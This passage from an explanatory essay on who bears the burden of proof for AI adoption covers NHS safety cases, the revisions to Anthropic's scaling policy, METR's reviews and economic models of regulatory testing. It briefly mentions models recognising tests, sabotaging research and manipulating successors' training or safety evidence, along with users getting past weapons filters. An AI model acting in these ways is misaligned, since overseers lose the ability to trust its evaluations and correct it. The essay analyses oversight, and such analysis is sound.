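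Kelly warned that organizations often lack anyone with the skills to challenge a safety case. Appointing an independent adviser may not help, since the Nimrod safety case had one, QinetiQ. The challenger also has to look for evidence against the claim. A hospital could give its pharmacist two days to try to make the scribe miss an allergy. The pharmacist might have the patient mumble the allergy, mention it while putting on a coat, or correct themselves halfway through, or might have the patient's daughter say it. The team would add any miss to the hazard log, and if the scribe caught every allergy, the hospital's claim would be stronger.

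Staff who write their own hospital's safety case know the clinics, but they may also be the people who want the scribe. Two neighboring hospitals could reduce this problem by looking for faults in each other's safety cases. Oskrochi and colleagues propose a central, preferably public database of makers' safety cases and a way for trusts to share their own. NHS England has promised example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes during 2026 and 2027.

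Shared examples would save work, but they would also make copying easier. Oskrochi and colleagues say some organizations have already adopted another's entire safety case without adapting it. A hospital that copied the scribe example would be claiming that a nurse records allergies at check-in, even if none of its nurses do.

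## Anthropic: whether a new model's dangers can be ruled out

A hospital can list what an AI scribe might get wrong because it knows what the scribe is for. The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder job, since a model that explains viruses to a biology student might also help someone turn a virus into a weapon. From October 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, required itself to show that each much stronger model lacked certain dangerous abilities. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having them. It dropped this rule in February 2026, when it could no longer tell from its tests whether the biological risk was low or high.

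### Whether "show that it's safe first" amounts to a ban

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. In the debate that followed on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk, some writers wanted a more lasting rule. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before going ahead, instead of critics having to show that it was dangerous.

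Opponents objected that this rule, read literally, bans AI development. Nobody can show that a general model will never help anyone do harm, just as no publisher can show this about a chemistry textbook. The rule would set the required probability in the threshold formula at 1, which makes sense only if the possible loss is infinite or the gain is zero.

Supporters replied that they wanted evidence rather than certainty. *Affirmative Safety* (2024), by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, proposed that regulators set an acceptable level of risk and that developers present evidence that they stay below it. The evidence could come from a model's behavior, internal workings and training, and from the company's security and emergency plans. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, recommended that developers write safety cases for their own decisions and for regulators.

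Suppose a regulator accepts a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 a year that a model helps somebody carry out a mass poisoning. A developer can't measure a risk that small by waiting to see how often it happens, but it can estimate the steps that lead to an attack. It might estimate a 1 in 10 chance that a determined group tries in a given year, a 1 in 100 chance that the model gives the group the help it lacks, and a 1 in 10 chance that the attack then works. The product is 1 in 10,000, so the model just passes. If testers instead find that the model gives the missing help one time in ten, the risk is 1 in 1,000 and the model fails.

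The rule relies on three numbers that are very hard to measure. Although it isn't a ban in principle, a strict regulator could make it one in practice by rejecting every estimate, while a lenient regulator could accept whatever the company wrote.

### What Anthropic had to show

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, called such policies "pauses done right" on LessWrong the following month. Simeon Campos, later a co-author of *Affirmative Safety*, complained that they didn't specify how much risk was acceptable.

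Version 2 made the burden on Anthropic more explicit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set several thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

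Testing began with a check, which took little effort, of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had fully tested. A model met that standard if its gain was equivalent to four times as much training computation, or if six months of improvements in techniques such as fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further tests.

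For a larger one, staff had to identify the most likely ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the model and produce strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They had to try hard to bring those skills out, including in versions without safety training, because safety training can make a model refuse to explain a step that it is able to explain. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

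The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judged the evidence. Anthropic was both proposer and judge, as Duolingo was when it decided what AI could handle. But if staff couldn't make "the required showing", Anthropic had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. In a footnote, the company said it might do this for a long time with models that weren't demonstrably close to the threshold.

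Failing the test led to stronger safeguards, not to a ban. Let S be the cost of those safeguards, including the harmless questions they block, and H the harm from releasing a dangerous model without them. If q is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, and the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth having when qH is larger than S, or

q > S / H.

If the harm a dangerous model could do without safeguards is 50 times the burden of applying them, Anthropic should apply them whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2%, even if the model is very probably harmless. Applying safeguards by default makes sense as long as their burden is small compared with the harm. That burden is far larger if the only adequate safeguard is to stop training.

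Anthropic then had to show that its safeguards made it highly unlikely that testers with a realistic attacker's resources could consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. If it couldn't, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling, though its two judges could approve quicker interim measures that gave the same level of protection.

### Claude Opus 4 gets stronger safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards it calls ASL-3. It had ruled out that earlier models could help a novice build a weapon. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could do so. Software screened questions and answers for dangerous material about weapons. The company also tightened its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

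If the burden of proof had been on objectors, they would have had to show that Opus 4 could help make a weapon. Anthropic's own tests hadn't shown that, so the company would have released the model with the older safeguards.

The extra protection seems to have been manageable for Anthropic, which later described the demands on its operations as reasonable (Anthropic, 2026). It also affected users, because filters can block harmless questions. If users ask a million harmless biology questions a month and a filter wrongly blocks one in 1,000, then 1,000 questions a month go unanswered.

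However, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard eight days before the release. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the weights, from the people it had to defend against. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may well be right, but a company that sets its own standard can change it shortly before having to meet it.

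### Whether a model can replace a junior researcher

In its policy log, Anthropic (2026) reported on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the research threshold. But the company found that this threshold, too, was "increasingly difficult" to rule out, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

This is difficult partly because a job has no fixed list of tasks. Suppose a model does eight out of ten sample research tasks well. It might still be able to do the job if the two failures are messy charts, but probably not if it twice failed to notice that an experiment was measuring the wrong thing. As in Epoch AI's tests, the details matter more than the average score.

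If Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold, it would have had to make an affirmative case about the danger of models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. The company judged that the model hadn't crossed it, but still published a report on its sabotage risk, as it had promised when it released Opus 4.5. The report contained much of the evidence that the affirmative case would have required.

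### The rewrite of February 24, 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the rule-out test. It said its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time studies like that end.

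Under the old rule, Anthropic could manage this uncertainty for the biological threshold that Opus 4 might have crossed, because the required safeguards were already in place. The problem was the higher thresholds, whose safeguards Anthropic had mostly left undefined. It now thought one company might be unable to build some of them, and cited the research organization RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". If Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a higher threshold and couldn't build the safeguards, it would have to stop.

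Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. It also saw little political support for regulation that would bind its competitors. So it separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
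| What Anthropic must show | That a notably stronger model is far enough below each danger threshold | How much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it |
| When | Ideally within about a month of a model becoming notably stronger | In a risk report every three to six months, with a shorter discussion of much stronger models in between |
| If the evidence is unclear | Treat the model as over the threshold and add safeguards | No automatic step, but the existing biological safeguards stay |
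| If safeguards fall short | Restrict deployment and further scaling | Delay only in situations that depend on competitors |
| Who judges | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the company's trust if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks |

The trust in the last row is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of Anthropic's board.

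Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also introduced a public list of nonbinding safety goals, on which the company grades itself. One was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays for reporting them. The target date was January 1, 2027, and according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on October 6, 2026. Because this goal has a date and a comparison group, it is much easier to check than a general promise of strong safeguards. If Anthropic misses a goal, it has to explain why, but it doesn't have to hold back a model.

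An outside review is compulsory only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They get a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days.

### The argument about competitors

Anthropic's main defense of the change is that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

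How much one company's pause reduces the risk depends on how its competitors respond. Suppose three companies each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from three points to two. If its customers and researchers move to the other two companies, and each of those then adds 1.5 points, the total stays at three. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and every developer can cite the second to justify continuing.

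In the new policy, Anthropic does promise to delay if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, or strong evidence that all such competitors can argue convincingly that their own models are safe. But the company admits that it often won't have enough information to know. If it is unsure about its competitors, it is free of the promise to delay, whereas under the old rule doubt about its own model counted against it.

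The old promise was weaker than it looked, though, because Anthropic hadn't specified most of the higher safeguards. A company facing a total stop might have quietly decided that the threshold was higher. In its risk reports, Anthropic must also admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are as bad, and explain why it is proceeding. This gives outsiders more to dispute than if Anthropic had only announced that its models hadn't crossed a threshold.

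They still depend on the company for the material. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights an admission by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that any rule based on safety arguments would work yet. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Because companies are under great pressure to continue, he expects auditors to approve dangerous models. He worries less that such a rule might stop development for too long. That worry is close to the old objection that the rule amounts to a ban, but Westover thinks the rule is more likely to be too lenient than too strict. He would rather have fixed limits, such as a six-month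 wait before a company uses a new model for AI research.

### Later versions and METR's review

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. In April it clarified that it could pause even when the policy didn't require it to. Later that month it let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

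Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8, redefined the threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if Anthropic could use the model to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles and it is plausible that automation is largely responsible. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computation and three times better algorithms, a ninefold gain. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain.

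AI doesn't count toward the threshold if it only keeps progress from slowing down. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, so that a lab would make half a normal year's progress without AI, and AI tools bring it back to a full year. AI is then responsible for half of the lab's progress, but the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic set it this way because it wants to detect AI progress that speeds itself up, which it acknowledged has been difficult to define.

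The bar is also much higher than under version 2, which required the affirmative case once a model could replace one junior researcher. The new policy's closest counterpart is a separate threshold for models with wide access and enough independence to carry out sabotage.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misaligned models on eight numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, so Anthropic gave Claude part of the job of checking Claude's own safety.

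METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers speed up. METR had seen extensive internal data, and its agreement with Anthropic allowed it to disclose the removals. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a lab doubled its pace would help any competitor. But readers can't check the removed evidence themselves and have to trust METR.

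Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the same assessment found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That isn't enough on its own to cross the threshold, because extra staff and computers could also explain the speed.

Five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

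The timing doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind, because an earlier version of the filing had already warned that the company might soon meet the threshold. Either way, Anthropic treated a doubtful case as meeting the threshold, as it had with Opus 4. But this time the finding triggers outside review of heavily edited reports, not a specific new safeguard.

### Fourteen days before a new model joins the research

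When Anthropic's staff let a new model do researchers' tasks, such as writing training code or designing experiments for its successor, the company proposes the handover, judges it and uses the results. The risk also differs from that of a wrong answer about a late payout, because one model could pass a flaw on to the next. Anthropic's own policy lists the possibility of a model manipulating its successors' training and the evidence about its own safety.

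On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment in full. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment, and it may get longer, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

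For two weeks, people and older models do the work by default, and nobody has to show that the new model is dangerous. After that, the wait no longer prevents the handover, whatever anyone has found, because the commitment doesn't require the model to achieve a particular result. Anthropic has a separate review before it uses models internally, which could catch a serious problem.

The two weeks could still produce useful evidence. Suppose staff give the new model 2,000 tasks a day that don't count as capabilities research, such as safety experiments, and check all its work. After 14 days they have 28,000 cases. If they find no sabotage, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate at about 1 in 9,300. But this works only if the checkers can recognize sabotage and the model behaves the same way after the ban ends.

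People will also argue about what counts as capabilities research. A program that cleans data for a safety experiment may work equally well for the next training run. Somebody has to decide whether writing it counts, and the researcher who wants to use the new model is likely to have the strongest opinion.

Critics think 14 days is far too short. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude take us to the point of no return, the waits would delay it by 84 days. He considers this generous because it assumes all progress stops during each wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more favorable. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Both figures are medians of very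 uncertain forecasts. He also sees value in practicing.

At the same time, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Lifland's group estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The training delay still sets a stricter burden of proof than the 14-day wait, because Anthropic itself has to be convinced before training starts and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

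Delay hurts the company and perhaps everyone else. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks that stopping and restarting from a worse position would be a blunder. But Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of doing too little. These writers disagree about L and G in the threshold formula, and better tests of Claude wouldn't settle that.

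### Other developers, and a government that can say no

Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability and during development for "Critical" ones. That July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used tests designed to give warning before a model reached a dangerous level. Once a model reached such a level, the company had to review a safety case before releasing it and, for some models that could speed up AI research, also before using it on a large scale internally. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust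 its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar ones, so its promises, like Anthropic's, depended partly on what other companies did.

Outside evaluators are a partial check on this. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. An evaluator who sits in on meetings may hear about a problem that no risk report mentions. But evaluators can only publish their objections, and the company still makes the decision.

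Amodei now wants the law to change that. According to the passages Lifland quotes, companies would have to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help improve its successors, and an agency could extend that period substantially. The government could also block releases, training or internal use that present "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

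Lifland supports the power to block because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks against the public's interest, but he doesn't see how officials could avoid contested judgments. His group estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

In the quoted passages, Amodei doesn't say who would bear the burden of proof when the government wants to block a model. If the biology tests were as ambiguous as Anthropic's recent ones, whether the company could go ahead would depend on who bore that burden.

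## How the burden of proof decides which risks are examined

When Anthropic revised what it had to show about its models, it also changed which tests it had a reason to run. In the other cases, too, the tests an organization had a reason to run depended on what it had to show.

| Case | Who must show what | Judge | Standard | Timing | Default | Examined | Not examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
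| Company AI mandates | A team that wants staff must show that AI can't do the work | Whoever approves new posts | "Demonstrate", with no number | Before hiring | No new staff | Whether AI saves enough work | Rare costly errors, security, loss of skills |
| Commonwealth Bank | The bank must show that it no longer needs the jobs | The bank, or a tribunal if someone complains | Balance of probabilities | After the bot went live | The cuts go ahead if nobody complains | Call volumes and staffing | The bot's wrong answers, callers who gave up |
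| US federal agencies | The agency must test high-impact AI and assess its effects | The agency's own officials | An "appropriate" level | Before use, or by April 2026 for older tools | Stop using the tool | Benefits, privacy and civil rights, where agencies did the work | Uses without the high-impact label |
| FDA 510(k) | The maker must show that its device matches an older one | The FDA | Substantial equivalence | Before sale | The device stays off the market | Accuracy | Patients' health, in nearly all cases |
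| Utah and Doctronic | The company must show that its renewals are sound | The state's AI office | No pass mark | In stages, during use | Physicians keep approving every renewal | Physicians' agreement with the AI | Patients' later health, so far |
| NHS safety cases | The maker and the hospital must each argue that the software is safe | The hospital | "Acceptably safe" | Before use | The software stays off, though it often runs anyway | Hazards that staff think of | Most tools, which have no safety case |
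| Anthropic until February 2026 | The company must show that a much stronger model lacks listed abilities | Two of its own executives | Strong evidence | Soon after a jump in ability | Stronger safeguards | Help with weapons, automated research | Harms without a threshold |

### Evidence follows the question

People who bear the burden of proof spend their time on the claim they have to support. A support team under Shopify's rule measures the share of AI drafts that staff must rewrite, because that share decides whether the team gets a new colleague. The maker of an X-ray program compares it with an older program. Doctronic measures how often physicians agree with its AI. All three measurements are useful, but shop owners would rather know whether they will lose money, and patients would rather know whether they will get sicker.

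Suppose Utah had let Doctronic move to phase 2 only after the company showed how many patients needed emergency care within 90 days of a renewal. Doctronic would still have had the burden of proof, but it would have had to follow its patients for three months, and the agreement rate would have been secondary.

Broad questions about risk often go partly unanswered. A federal impact assessment has to cover privacy, civil rights and the effects of not using AI, and an NHS hazard log has to cover anything that could hurt a patient, but most federal high-impact uses and most NHS digital tools lacked some of the required paperwork. The FDA and Utah ask narrower questions and usually get an answer. However, they are also outside judges who can withhold permission, so the breadth of the questions may not explain the missing paperwork.

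Risks to people who take no part in the decision get the least attention. A caller who gives up on a voice bot isn't a party to the dispute about redundancies. An applicant ranked 600th by a tool can't ask for a test, and neither can a shop owner whose payout goes to a stranger. The exceptions are cases where a rule requires someone to check for harm to outsiders. NHS staff look for harm to patients because their standard requires it, and Anthropic tested for help with weapons because its policy named weapons. In such cases, outsiders' protection depends on which harms the rule's writers thought to include.

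### Why an applicant stops testing

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) offers a fairly simple economic explanation for this by modeling approval as persuasion. An applicant pays for research and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. A judge gains from approving a good product, loses from approving a bad one, and pays nothing for the research. The model fits a drug company facing a regulator, as well as a division that wants headquarters to launch its product. The energy supplier's software team is in much the same position as that division.

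Both sides see the results as they arrive and revise p, the probability that the product is good. A judge who has to decide immediately approves once p reaches L/(L + G), the same threshold as for any handover. The applicant applies as soon as p reaches that threshold, and gives up if p falls so low that more research isn't worth its cost.

Suppose G equals L, so the judge approves at 0.5, and p starts at 0.3. If research were free, the applicant would continue until p either rose to 0.5 or fell to zero. The average of p must stay at 0.3, so p reaches 0.5 in 60% of cases. Out of 100 products, the judge would approve 60, of which 30 would be good and 30 bad. The gains and losses cancel out, so the judge is no better off than if it had rejected all 100. More testing would help the judge, but the applicant has no reason to do it after getting approval.

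In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the judge asks only whether the product is good, but the same reasoning applies to which questions an applicant studies. If the judge's L doesn't include shop owners' losses, no finding about them can change the decision, so an applicant who pays for one is buying evidence the judge won't use.

A judge can also refuse to decide until it has seen more evidence. When p is exactly at the threshold, approving is worth nothing to the judge on average, so it loses nothing by waiting for free evidence that might raise p further. The applicant expects this and gives up sooner after poor early results, because it would need to run more tests, which might still not be enough. The judge therefore gets more evidence about products that start well and less about products that start badly, some of which are good. A Shopify team is in the applicant's position if its manager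 can always suggest one more prompt.

In the model, the judge does better by announcing a standard of proof beforehand and keeping to it. The best standard is lower than the one the judge would insist on case by case, because an easier target keeps applicants testing for longer. Applicants gain from this arrangement too. Utah's agreement with Legion Health sets the standard in advance, while the state's contract with Doctronic left it open.

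Henry and Ottaviani link these arrangements to the history of American drug law. Early in the twentieth century, companies chose when to sell a drug, and doctors had to decide based on whatever evidence there was. After some 106 people died from a medicine that contained a toxic solvent, a 1938 law required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug, and the FDA gradually gained the power to ask for more. The thalidomide disaster led to amendments in 1962 that let the FDA set its standards before the research began.

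Under all three arrangements, the applicant gives up too early, because it weighs the cost of research against its own profit. Suppose a first trial disappoints, leaving a 10% chance that a second trial, costing $2 million, would win approval. Approval is worth $10 million to the company and, on average, $40 million to patients. The company would spend $2 million for an expected return of $1 million, so it stops, even though the expected return to the company and patients together is $5 million. In the model, when research is costly enough, it is better to let the applicant make a single request that the judge must accept or reject at once, because a judge who can't hold out for more evidence discourages less research.

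### When a useless product is worth submitting

In that model the applicant knows no more about the product than the judge does, but a software team has usually watched its assistant fail in ways the test may not catch. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, asks how a regulator should set its test when applicants know how good their products are and the regulator doesn't.

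Suppose a test costs $2 million and a useless product has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $10 million, a company that applies with a useless product gets back $0.5 million on average, a net loss of $1.5 million. If approval is worth $100 million, it gets back $5 million on average, a net gain of $3 million. So companies have a financial reason to submit useless products to this test when the market is large, but not when it is small.

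Let C be the cost of the test, V the value of approval, and a the share of useless products that pass. Applying with a useless product pays when aV is larger than C, so to deter it the regulator needs

a ≤ C / V.

If a test costs $2 million, the highest safe false-pass rate is 20% when approval is worth $10 million and 2% when it is worth $100 million. At those rates, the company breaks even.

Tetenov argues for setting the test this way because good ideas are scarce and bad ones are almost unlimited. Anyone could invent thousands of school reforms that don't work, and if 5% of them passed by luck, they would outnumber the good ones. The regulator also can't tell how well its test deters people, because those who stay away leave no record.

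Deterrence may also explain why regulators use demanding standards. A regulator that only wanted the better of two treatments would pick whichever did better in the trial, however small the margin. In *An economic theory of statistical testing*, Tetenov (2016) calculates that justifying a 5% standard solely by the harm from mistakes, taking their size into account, would require weighing the harm of a bad approval 102 times as heavily as the loss from a missed good one. Keeping out applicants who know their product doesn't work is a less extreme reason. Tetenov estimates that a standard of around 15% would deter them in an average late-stage drug trial, which is looser than what regulators normally demand.

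The share of approved drugs that work depends on how much companies earn from approval, as well as on the trial's error rate. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a $10 million trial that 80% of effective drugs and 5% of useless ones pass. If approval earns $1 billion, submitting useless drugs is profitable on average. With 20 useless drugs submitted for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless. If approval earns $100 million, companies with useless drugs would lose money on average by running the trial, so they don't, and every approved drug works.

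Bates and colleagues also apply the rule to simplified versions of the FDA's standards, assuming $50 million in trial costs. If the FDA requires two positive trials, a useless drug is approved about once in 1,600 attempts, and testing one is profitable only if approval would earn around $100 billion. If one positive trial out of two is enough, testing a useless drug that would earn $10 billion is worth $444 million on average to a company willing to gamble. The FDA is rarely that lenient, but it approved Aduhelm after one trial with a significant result and one without.

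Real companies are seldom sure that their product is useless, and a failed product can bring lawsuits that the formula leaves out. A looser standard than the formula suggests will also deter a risk-averse company, though such caution may keep some good products out. In this line of work, *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) examines how a regulator's losses change with the pass mark once applicants respond to it. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) treats the decision to apply as information about what the applicant privately knows. For example, a company that pays $2 million to take a hard test has shown some confidence in its product.

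Bates and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no decision with a limit on earnings that rises with the strength of the evidence. For the $2 million test, a regulator could allow $10 million in earnings after a good result that useless products get 10% of the time, and $100 million after an outstanding result that they get 1% of the time. On average, a useless product would earn $1 million from each possibility, which together would just cover the test. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the approach to adaptive trials, with a regulator deciding how widely a company may market a treatment. Utah's phases resemble this, except that Doctronic's reward is less supervision rather than a higher limit on its income.

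### Cheap tests and unpaid objectors

Testing office software costs far less than a drug trial, so the cost deters hardly anyone from seeking approval. At $40 an hour, the 17 hours it takes to check 100 of the energy supplier's complaints cost about $670. If approval is worth $500,000 to the software team, a team that knew its system was bad would be deterred only if the chance of passing were below 0.13%. A system that fails seriously once in 1,000 cases passes a 100-complaint check about 90% of the time.

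With 3,000 cases, the test costs $20,000, the highest safe rate is 4%, and the bad system passes 5% of the time. Trying is still barely profitable, but stops being profitable at about 3,200 cases. A longer test costs more and lets fewer bad systems through.

This assumes the team gets only one attempt. If it can draw new cases after each failure and report only the run that worked, it will need about 20 attempts on average. Those would cost $400,000 if it finished every run, and less if it stopped each run at the first failure. The team would still gain more than it spent, so the judge also needs to know how many times it tried.

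Objectors make the same calculation, but with less favorable numbers. Suppose a clerk at the company that answers payout questions suspects that the assistant sometimes sends shop owners' money to strangers. Checking 3,000 drafts at four minutes each would take 200 hours, and if one draft in 1,000 had this error, the clerk would probably find about three. Shop owners would get nearly all the benefit, while the clerk would fall behind on ordinary work and might look hostile to AI. Under a mandate like Shopify's, the assistant stays in use if the clerk says nothing.

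Putting the burden on the proposer doesn't automatically solve this. Management may allow the software team 200 hours of paid time, but the team will spend them on shop owners' losses only if the judge asks about those losses.

### Ways round a burden

A proposer can also avoid the test. In the earlier example, the test costs $2 million and approval is worth $10 million. If 80% of useful products pass, a company with a useful product makes $6 million on average by testing. If it could instead write a cheap memo declaring that the rule doesn't apply, with a 90% chance that nobody overturns it, it would make about $9 million on average. A company with a useless product, which would lose $1.5 million on average by testing, could make the same $9 million with a memo.

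Allowing a memo in place of a test therefore lets in bad products and removes the evidence about good ones. If reviewers overturned half of these memos, and a company whose memo was overturned got nothing, writing one would be worth $5 million on average, and the company with the useful product would test instead. The other company would still write the memo unless being caught cost it more than $10 million.

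**Relabelling the use.** Federal agencies have often concluded that a tool isn't high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly, as FedScoop reports.

The federal hiring memo contains a better check than the label itself. OPM calls the question "functional, not formal". If an official's recorded reasons for rejecting an applicant just repeat the AI's reasons, with no independent check of the application, the agency should treat the tool as high-impact. An auditor could compare the two sets of reasons in 50 rejections. If 40 matched almost word for word, the officials were probably approving the AI's decisions. But the agency makes its own determination, and OPM's memo doesn't require an outside audit.

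The proposer and the objector can each choose a comparison that suits their case. Suppose an AI system answers 4% of the energy supplier's complaints wrongly, compared with 2% for the supplier's staff and 6% for an old chatbot. On 50,000 complaints, the proposer can correctly report 1,000 fewer errors than the chatbot, and the objector can correctly report 1,000 more than the staff. The useful comparison is with whatever would handle the complaints if the company rejected the system.

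Device makers have a similar choice when they pick a predicate, and Anthropic now makes some of its promises to delay depend on what its competitors do.

**Calling it a pilot.** The Small Business Administration (SBA) paused its use of AI while it revised its policies, except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The pause was still in force in April 2026. In January the agency had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot, FedScoop reports, and in July it announced a new phase that formalized the pilot (SBA, 2026). In September its inspector general complained that a fraud pilot, apparently this one, was missing from the AI inventory. By then the agency was deploying the software to help investigate and prosecute fraud, which is hard to describe as a limited trial.

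A genuine pilot does little harm because it covers few cases, but for the same reason it reveals little about rare failures. If the energy supplier gives its system 5% of complaints for three months, the system will handle 625 cases. A system that fails seriously once in 1,000 cases would have a 54% chance of handling all 625 without a serious failure.

OMB's memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the seven practices. Its definition of AI also excludes software that follows only rules written by people. A program that rejects benefit claims using a badly written rule would therefore fall outside the memorandum, while a trained model that made fewer mistakes on the same claims would have to meet all seven practices. The agency may still have other duties for the rule-based program.

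Companies can avoid the burden of proof in similar ways. A team can adopt an assistant without requesting more staff, and an employer can reduce its workforce by not replacing people who leave. A proposer that writes its own rule can also change it, as Anthropic did with its security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic at least published the change, so outsiders could object.

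### What the burden doesn't explain

Some of the differences in the table come from the stakes, since a patient can lose their sight if diabetic eye disease is missed, while a bad prototype wastes an afternoon. There would probably be more evidence about the eye software no matter who had to produce it, because its maker could have to answer to injured patients and its buyers are doctors.

The difficulty of providing evidence also depends on the sector. Hospitals have archives of X-rays, experts can usually agree on whether a lung has collapsed, and medical regulators have decades of experience reading trials. A company deciding whether AI can write its reports may have no old reports with agreed marks, so if it had to provide evidence, it would first need to invent a way to measure quality.

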